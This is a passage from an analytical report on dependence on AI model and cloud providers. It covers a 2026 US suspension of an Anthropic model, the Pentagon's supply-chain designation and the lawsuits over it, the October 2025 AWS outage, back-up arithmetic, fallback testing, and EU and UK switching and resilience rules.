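A company that had spent a year adapting its work to Fable 5 would have found this much harder. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* warns that going back to an earlier model from the same provider is rarely enough for critical work. That seems too pessimistic about June, when the earlier model was still the familiar one, but it may be right about a later suspension. Gartner advises companies to budget for a minimum back-up despite the expense.

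Foreign banks began to look for more providers because they feared abruptly losing the best models again, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. Some European regulators had reportedly raised concerns in private about dependence on a few suppliers. The banks were also worried about rising costs, and looking for other providers doesn't mean that they have moved any work. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint told IT Brew, in *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, that a lot of people were now planning better than they ever had. GuidePoint sells security services, so it benefits from such planning.

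Forrester thinks it is a mistake to respond by switching entirely to a European or Chinese model, since that only replaces dependence on one government with dependence on another. But it recommends keeping such models as back-ups to spread the risk, along with models that a company runs itself.

A second American provider would have been enough for the insurer's accident summaries, but it might not have been for work that only the very best models can do. An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in late June, but at first only for a small group of government-approved partners, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). For a few days, most customers could not get the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI, and the US government was involved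 in both cases. Meanwhile, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai had the best score of any available model on at least one test of long tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The US government, itself an Anthropic customer, had already clashed with the company that year over how it could use Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

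On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth's announcement prohibited any company that did business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for their civilian work. The formal documents that followed in early March were narrower. They excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems, gave the department 180 days to remove its products, and required officials to write the restriction into current and future defence contracts. The legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain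 Risk “Designation”* reports that the government later acknowledged that contractors could still use Claude commercially. In April, the news site MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. A contractor that uses Claude for its other work therefore needs a different model for its Pentagon work and has to keep the two apart.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results conflict:

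| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A 2018 supply-chain security law with a broader definition of risk |
| Early ruling | Suspended the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
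| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but holds that it could not use section 3252 to make all its contractors boycott a supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

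The appeals court in Washington considered only the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and in the majority's view that was enough for the law to apply. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has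 overturned similar rulings.

The dispute changed federal buying quickly, but outside the Pentagon much of the change didn't last. Within hours of Trump's post, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, withdrew Claude from its shared AI platform. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. After the first California ruling, GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, including to the list that agencies buy from. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using an earlier version of Mythos that month.

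The Pentagon's experience also shows how hard it is to leave a supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, yet he wanted up to six more months of service while it switched. The department could count on that time because it set the deadline itself, whereas Fable 5's customers had only hours to switch.

The more lasting change may be in contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the Pentagon could buy models from five providers and get the same terms from all of them. Other customers benefit from competition over terms only if providers are free to refuse some terms, and a provider that depends on defence contracts may now be less willing to refuse.

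The case also shows a limit to what customers gain by holding their own copy of a model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Contractors still had to stop using it, because the order applied to them as well as to Anthropic.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A technical fault can disable several AI services at once. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, AWS's data centres in northern Virginia began to fail. Amazon traced the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

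Software finds the DynamoDB database through a list of network addresses that automated programs keep up to date. One of these programs ran late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as part of routine clean-up, which left no addresses. The database was still there, but other software could no longer find it.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual machines had a backlog, and faulty health checks were taking working equipment out of service. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

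Perplexity, a search engine that offers models from several developers, was one of the AI services that went down. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed the AWS fault. Offering several models could not keep Perplexity running, because the service around them depended on AWS. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, AWS was working normally and only the model was unavailable.

Using a second AWS region would have protected many customers, but not completely. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half because Redshift was checking their identity through Virginia. Few of them could have known about that connection before it failed.

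### What a shared cause does to a back-up

The arithmetic of back-ups changes a great deal once two suppliers have something in common. A supplier that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Suppose a customer has two such suppliers and can switch between them instantly. If their failures are independent, the customer has no service only when both happen to fail together:

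0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = 0.88 hours, or about 53 minutes a year

Now suppose that 0.4 points of each supplier's 1% come from a cause they share, such as one cloud region. That cause always disables both. Only the other 0.6 points are independent:

(0.004 + 0.006 × 0.006) × 8,760 hours = about 35 hours a year

The second supplier still saves the customer 52 hours of downtime a year, but the customer has 40 times as much downtime as it would if the two suppliers failed independently.

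| Part of each supplier's 1% that is shared | Time without either supplier, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 0.1 points | 9.5 hours |
| 0.2 points | 18 hours |
| 0.4 points | 35 hours |
| All of it | 88 hours |

Nearly all of the 35 hours come from the shared cause, and chance overlaps add only 19 minutes. A third supplier that used the same cloud region would therefore save the customer less than 19 minutes a year. Replacing the second supplier with one that shared only half as much with the first would save about 17 hours.

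A fault in the customer's own equipment can also cut off every model at once. If all requests pass through one model gateway and it is down 0.1% of the time, the customer loses almost nine hours of access a year, ten times the 53 minutes it hoped for, however many models are behind the gateway.

The figures are invented, and customers can rarely find out how much their suppliers share, but past failures offer some guidance. An outage like Amazon's lasts 0.17% of a year. If it disabled both suppliers, it alone would cause more than 16 times the yearly downtime expected from two independent ones. A yearly average is less useful for an event as rare and long as the Fable 5 suspension, which lasted 19 days. A supplier with a 1% failure rate would take about five years to have that much downtime.

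### Which remedy fits which threat

A customer therefore has to choose a back-up according to what it fears most.

| Threat | Second model from another provider | Same model on a second cloud | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Helps if the rival is good enough and cheaper | Rarely helps, because clouds tend to charge the developer's price | Helps, though rented machines can become dearer |
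| Model retirement | Helps if the customer has tested the rival | May gain some time if the clouds' dates differ | Protects the copy already held |
| Outage at the model provider | Helps if the rival has spare capacity | Helps if the cloud runs the model itself | Helps |
| Government order | Helps if the order covers only one company or model | Does not help if the developer has to withdraw the model | Protects the copy already held, unless the order forbids its use |
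| Shared cloud failure | Helps only if the rival runs elsewhere | Helps if the application can move too | Helps if the machines are outside that cloud |

The same model on a second cloud is usually the easiest backup to arrange, because the prompts and tests stay the same, but it protects against the fewest threats. For many businesses, the best compromise is probably a second provider's model on a different cloud, plus an open-weight model for the simplest tasks that must never stop.

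### How to test a fallback

A fallback is the model or service a company uses when its usual one fails. Whether it is worth paying for depends on what an interruption would cost, but an untested fallback may be worthless.

A company first has to find out where it uses each model. Forrester recommends listing every process that has a particular model's name written into it. Greenberg Traurig also suggests checking aliases, names such as "latest" that can start pointing to a new model without any change to the application. Bought software belongs on the list too, because its maker may have built it on the same model and have no fallback. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the US health department told staff to look for dependencies and alternatives when it was already shutting Claude off.

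Next, the insurer needs to know whether the second model's work is acceptable. It could pick 300 past accident reports at random, have claims handlers write down what a correct summary of each must contain, and decide in advance which mistakes would count as serious. If the second model makes no serious mistakes in all 300, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The same result on only 60 reports would show only that the rate is probably below 5%, at the same level of confidence. Rare but costly cases, such as accidents with several injured people, need a separate sample because a random one may contain few of them.

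The fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose the insurer sends 600 requests a minute at its busiest, but its account with the second provider allows only 100. After an hour, 30,000 requests would be waiting. A test with ten reports would not reveal this, so the insurer should ask the provider for a higher limit and then run the fallback at full load for a while. It can also decide in advance which work to postpone.

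The insurer then runs a live drill. On a quiet weekday, it blocks its own access to the main provider and measures how long claims handlers wait for usable summaries. The drill should imitate different failures, because software may respond to them differently. An overloaded model may answer slowly, while a withdrawn one may return an error at once. A gateway that switches only when an answer is slow could keep sending requests to the withdrawn model. The gateway should also alert staff whenever it switches, because they may otherwise not notice for weeks that they are using a weaker model.

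Agents need extra care because they take actions as well as write text. If an agent loses its model just after sending a claimant a letter, the replacement might send the letter again. The insurer can prevent this by recording each completed action outside the model and having the new agent check that record before acting. The fallback model should have the same limits as the main model on what it can open and change. Greenberg Traurig advises checking beforehand whether customer contracts or industry rules require a review of the substitute, and recording when the switch happened.

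One drill should disable the whole cloud region, not just the model. It may show that the second model works but the policy database, the login system or the gateway is still in the failed region.

Finally, the insurer should practise switching back to its main model. A restored model may have new filters, as Fable 5 did, so the insurer should rerun its 300 reports on it before returning. It should also repeat the accuracy test whenever either provider changes its model, and perhaps hold a short drill every three months.

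## What competition and resilience rules require

Even if the insurer's fallback passes every drill, its contract may let the cloud provider charge for moving data out or allow too little time to collect it. EU law already limits some of these obstacles. Britain and the United States have relied more on investigating individual companies. Financial regulators also require banks and insurers to plan how they would leave important suppliers.

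### How a customer leaves under the Data Act

The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. The right covers rented software and development platforms as well as raw computing, according to *The New Switching Regime*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), points out that American providers must comply even if they reach European customers only through a reseller.

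The provider has to write the right into the contract, with a limit on each stage:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice before the move begins | At most two months |
| The move itself | At most 30 days, or seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Extension at the customer's request | Once, for as long as the customer thinks it needs |
| Time to collect remaining data afterwards | At least 30 days |

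Suppose the insurer gives two months' notice on 1 February 2027. The move starts on 1 April and should end by 1 May. Until then the provider must keep the service running and secure, and give reasonable help. The insurer can retrieve any data it left behind until at least 31 May, after which the provider must erase the data. A provider that wants more than 30 days for the move must justify this within 14 working days of the request.

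The contract must list every kind of data the customer can take when leaving. A provider may hold back data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets, but only if this doesn't impede or delay the move. The provider must also tell customers which of its services are very costly, or practically impossible, to leave. Reading this information before choosing could help buyers who would otherwise compare only opening prices.

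When a customer leaves, a provider may charge egress fees only up to its own cost of the switch. That limit has applied since January 2024, and from 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge these fees at all. A company that would have paid $10,000 to move 200 terabytes at 5 cents a gigabyte will then pay no fee.

The rule helps customers less if they use two clouds in parallel. Providers may still charge them for moving data between the clouds, but only enough to cover costs. If that cost is 1 cent a gigabyte, a company that copies the same 200 terabytes to a second cloud every month would pay $24,000 a year instead of $120,000. The law still makes leaving a cloud cheaper than keeping a second one ready, although a buyer often needs the second one to make its threat to leave believable.

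The technical duties depend on what the customer rents. A provider of raw computing, such as servers and networks, must take all reasonable measures to help the customer get equivalent results on the new cloud. Providers of databases and other software have a lighter duty, which is to open their interfaces free of charge and follow common standards once the EU has published them. Where no standard exists, they must export the data in a common machine-readable format. The insurer can therefore export its claims data from AWS's own database, but it still has to rewrite the software that uses the data. No provider has to develop new technology or hand over its intellectual property.

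Trial versions are exempt from all of this. If a provider has built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell it widely, it can still charge for switching and doesn't have to ensure equivalent results. An agent that a provider builds specially for the insurer might fall under this exception. The provider has to tell the insurer that the exception applies before the insurer signs.

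### Whether the right covers AI models

The Data Act covers services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. This definition doesn't mention AI models, and lawyers disagree about how broad it is. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that the answer may depend on whether one looks at the infrastructure behind a service or at what the customer receives. That choice could decide whether resellers and many sellers of online software have to comply.

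A model sold through an API fits the first reading well, because each request uses processors that many customers share. On the second reading, a model provider could argue that the insurer buys summaries and never controls any computing. The case for coverage seems stronger for a model in Amazon Bedrock, a cloud provider's own catalogue, than for one bought directly from its developer. Claude in Microsoft Foundry is harder to classify, because Microsoft bills for it but Anthropic runs it. A court may have to decide which company must help the customer leave.

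If the Act does apply, the insurer could probably export its stored conversations, uploaded files and agent transcripts, because the right covers data that customers put into a service or generate by using it. It probably couldn't demand a fine-tuned model's weights, because the provider would claim them as its own intellectual property.

The right also doesn't guarantee that another provider will accept the insurer. Most of the duties fall on the provider the customer is leaving. The new provider must cooperate in good faith once a switch is under way, but it can still refuse a customer or run short of capacity. The switching rules don't help a customer whose provider ends the relationship, as happened to Windsurf, because the process starts with the customer's decision to leave.

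### Fixed-term contracts and the proposed amendments

The most expensive uncertainty affects customers who have committed to a minimum spend. According to Greenberg Traurig, it is unclear whether the Data Act lets a customer end any fixed-term contract early, or only move its data while the contract continues.

Suppose a company has committed to spend $1 million a year for three years and wants to leave after the first. Leaving costs $2 million if it still owes the full remaining amount, or $500,000 if the provider can charge a penalty of a quarter of that amount. Either sum is far larger than the $10,000 egress fee that the Act abolishes.

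The EU's legislators are considering changes that would settle part of this question in the providers' favour. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council's draft would expressly allow "proportionate" penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. The Data Act's preamble already implies that such penalties are lawful, but a clear rule would be easier to enforce. The draft doesn't define "proportionate" or specify whether a penalty would be added to other payments due under the contract.

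The package would also create two exemptions, which the European Commission describes as relief for smaller companies and for providers of custom-made services. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that they would cover only contracts signed before 12 September 2025, would not apply to raw computing, and would leave the ban on switching charges in place. Most businesses have signed or renewed their AI contracts since then, so the exemptions are less of a threat to AI buyers than the rule on penalties, which would apply to providers of every size.

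None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Swedish business federation's *Digital Omnibus* reports that divisions within the EPP, the largest political group in the Parliament, led to a pause in negotiations there. A draft opinion for the European Parliament (2026) accepts that small providers need some relief but warns that broad exemptions would weaken customers' right to move their data.

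### The gatekeeper decisions on AWS and Azure

The Data Act applies to cloud providers of any size, while the Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only gatekeepers. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission extended the DMA to cloud services for the first time by designating AWS and Azure as gatekeeper services (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until early June 2027.

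The Commission had opened its investigations on 18 November 2025 with help from the Dutch competition authority. The DMA's usual test presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Neither cloud met these thresholds, so the Commission had to show from other evidence that businesses depend on them to reach customers.

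It found that AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Their size and range make customers strongly dependent on them, and features that work only on one cloud make it hard to leave. Many businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail use the two clouds to run services for consumers, which partly answers Amazon's objection that a cloud is not a gateway to consumers. The answer is weaker for a customer like the insurer, whose summaries only its own staff read.

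In June, the European Commission called the companies' AI tools decisive for customers' choice of cloud. It also found that AI was greatly increasing demand for cloud services and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand. The December announcement makes a more cautious claim, that large investments in AI reinforce an existing dependence. On either account, a customer may choose a cloud for the models available there, then find that its databases and staff skills keep it there after the models have changed.

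Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has a point about fairness, because a customer that moves from Azure to Google's cloud will keep the Data Act's protection but lose the DMA's. But Google's growth doesn't make it easier for a company that has built its systems on Azure to leave.

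### What the gatekeepers will have to do

According to *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026), DMA rules make it easier to transfer data, switch providers and use several at once. Gatekeepers must give customers free access to the data they generate, and must not use business customers' confidential data to compete with them. They also must not require customers to sign up for one gatekeeper service to get another, or set disproportionate general conditions for ending a service.

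The duty on data use could matter to a software company that runs on AWS and competes with one of Amazon's own products. The duty on ending a service might limit penalties in standard contracts, where the Data Act is vague, but it may not apply to terms that a large customer negotiated.

The DMA doesn't set cloud prices, and its duty to offer fair access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not clouds. It also does little about model providers. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the DMA has no separate category for AI models. So although the DMA may stop AWS from making it hard to leave Bedrock, it can't stop Anthropic from raising the price of Claude.

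The Commission is unsure whether duties written mainly for consumer platforms suit clouds. To find out, it opened a third investigation in November 2025, which was still under way when it designated the two companies, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The investigation could lead to duties designed for clouds, such as rules on how well rival services must work together. Until then, the practical effect of the designation will depend on talks between the Commission and the companies.

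Earlier cases suggest how long that could take. In October 2023, Meta announced that Facebook and Instagram users must either accept personalised advertising or pay. The Commission ruled in April 2025 that this broke the DMA and fined Meta €200 million. Meta did not offer users an option that used less of their data until 2026. In a separate case, Apple cooperated and improved the screen on which iPhone users choose a browser, so the Commission closed the case within about a year.

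Lawsuits are slow too. Apple and Meta challenged parts of their designations in 2023, and the EU's General Court still hadn't ruled when the Commission reported in May 2026. Amazon's challenge could take as long, but it won't suspend the duties unless a court separately orders a suspension.

### Britain and the United States

British customers have no equivalent of the Data Act. At the end of its cloud investigation in July 2025, the CMA recommended considering AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status". This is the closest British equivalent of gatekeeper status, and it lets the regulator write rules for a single company. The CMA has so far relied on voluntary changes by the two companies to their cloud services, and has used its formal powers on Microsoft's business software instead.

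That choice makes some sense because Microsoft charges more to license its software on rival clouds, and neither better data formats nor free transfers can reduce that cost. If the CMA gives Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, it could regulate those charges directly. Voluntary changes to fees can come sooner than an order, but customers depend on the companies to maintain them.

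The CMA also looked at partnerships between cloud and model companies. In 2024 and 2025 it decided that under British merger law it could not investigate in depth Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

American authorities have studied the same partnerships but have imposed no duties on them. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal competition authorities, reported that the deals required model providers to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that this could make it harder for the providers to change clouds. OpenAI has since spread its purchases across more clouds by renegotiating with Microsoft, without any authority requiring it to.

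In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. The court's ruling that September forbids Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. This may help rival chatbots reach consumers, but it does little to help businesses move their work from one model to another.

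No US federal law gives cloud customers a general right to switch. An American insurer therefore depends on its contract and on any worldwide changes providers make in response to European rules.

### Exit plans in banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes most banks and insurers responsible for the risks from their technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier too heavily. It then needs a written exit plan that names alternatives, and must test the plan and review it regularly. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves away.

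DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to include an AI model that a firm uses over the internet. Whether an insurer needs a full exit plan for the model depends on what the model does. Writing accident summaries that staff could write by hand is probably not an important function. If an AI agent decided claims and paid customers, its failure could stop the insurer from meeting its obligations, so the full requirements would probably apply.

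DORA also lets EU supervisors inspect the suppliers on which many financial firms depend. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that first list. Supervisors therefore can't use these powers to check Anthropic's own preparations, even though the insurer must plan for losing Claude.

Britain's financial regulators similarly expect firms to plan for both an orderly exit from an important supplier and a sudden one. A separate regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, lets the Treasury put major suppliers under direct supervision. The Treasury had not named any by January 2026, when a committee of MPs criticised the delay. Cloud and model providers could both qualify if enough of the financial system came to depend on them.

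Resilience rules may do more to support second sources than competition law does, because they stop firms from postponing the work of arranging one. They also help with the externality that makes buyers reluctant to support a smaller provider. If every large insurer has to name and test an alternative, more of them will pay for one. But a bank can comply by planning to move from AWS to Azure, and if its rivals all plan the same move, Azure may not have enough capacity for them all when they need it.

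### How much of the cost the law removes

The rules reduce different parts of the cost of moving:

| Rule | What becomes cheaper or easier | What the customer still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Ending the service, exporting data and transferring it | Rewriting software, testing another model and perhaps a minimum spend |
| DMA duties for AWS and Azure | Taking data elsewhere and combining rival services | Cloud prices and the terms of independent model providers |
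| Voluntary changes in Britain | Egress fees and links between clouds | Higher Microsoft licence charges on rival clouds |
| DORA and British financial rules | A sudden move, because the firm has prepared for it | The yearly cost of keeping the plan usable |

When a customer switches AI providers, the costs that the Data Act leaves in place are usually larger than those it removes. The company whose three engineers need six weeks to move an application spends $72,000 on that work. If it also has to move 200 terabytes, a $10,000 egress fee brings the total to $82,000, and the Data Act saves it that fee, about an eighth of the total. An application that sends only short prompts to a model stores little data with the provider, so its owner saves almost nothing. The Act helps more when a company moves all its systems to another cloud, because it may have years of records to transfer and needs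 its old provider's cooperation.

The rules also offer little protection from governments. Under the European Union's Data Act, cloud providers must try to prevent foreign authorities from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European law. They normally have to warn the customer before complying with such a demand, although law enforcement cases can be an exception. Accident reports with names and injuries are personal data and fall under other rules. These safeguards against data demands also don't apply to an order that stops a service, like the one against Fable 5. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would address that risk by making some public bodies buy from suppliers under European control.

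### Early signs of an effect

Fee changes by providers have been more visible than switching by customers. Shortly before the Data Act's switching rules took effect in September 2025, Microsoft offered European customers data transfers at cost for work that runs on several clouds. Google went beyond what the law requires and made such transfers free in the EU and Britain. Both companies linked their offers to the new rules, which is good evidence that the Act, or the prospect of it, lowered one part of switching costs.

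Market shares are weak evidence of whether customers switched providers. Google gained on AWS in the year after the rules took effect, but the market grew so fast that Google could have done so through new AI work, without taking over any existing systems from AWS. The figures also cover the whole world, while the Data Act protects only customers in the EU. If switching in Europe had become much easier, one might expect smaller providers to have gained too, but the three largest companies together lost hardly any share.

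The Commission's own decision is a further reason for doubt, because fifteen months after the Data Act's switching rules took effect, the Commission still found that proprietary features made AWS and Azure hard to leave. But much of its evidence probably dates from before customers could use their new rights, and many companies may be waiting for switching charges to end in January. A 2027 survey comparing European customers with similar American ones would be a fairer test, and it should cover discounts as well as switching.

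### Whether compliance protects the largest providers

A common objection is that such rules strengthen the companies they target, because large firms can afford lawyers and small ones can't. Suppose it costs $500,000 to build export tools, document data formats and rewrite contracts. That is 5% of annual revenue for a provider that makes $10 million a year, but 0.0005% for one that makes $100 billion. Pinsent Masons notes that the Data Act's switching rules, unlike its other chapters, have no exception for small and medium-sized providers.

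Unclear rules make the problem worse. *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), by the Belgian consultancy Supramundane Agency, argues that legal uncertainty favours incumbents, which can treat it as a cost of doing business. A start-up that sells a specialised model may not know whether the Data Act applies to it. Its lawyers might advise it to comply just in case, while a larger rival can afford to defend a narrower reading in court.

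But exempting small providers also puts them at a disadvantage. A young company is a bigger risk for a customer than AWS, because it may fail or raise its prices once the customer depends on it. A legal right to leave reduces that risk, much as a licensed second manufacturer reduced it for chip buyers, and could make the first sale easier. If only large providers had to offer the right, cautious customers would have one more reason to choose them. A small provider could promise the same terms in its own contract, though customers may trust a promise more if a regulator can enforce it.

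The objection is weakest against the DMA's cloud decisions, which bind only Amazon and Microsoft and impose no direct costs on smaller competitors. Under the Data Act, clearer definitions and free standard tools would help small providers more than exemptions for old contracts would. The Act already provides part of this help by requiring the Commission to draft standard contract clauses that any provider can use. These clauses reduce a small firm's legal work, but the firm still has to build the export tools.
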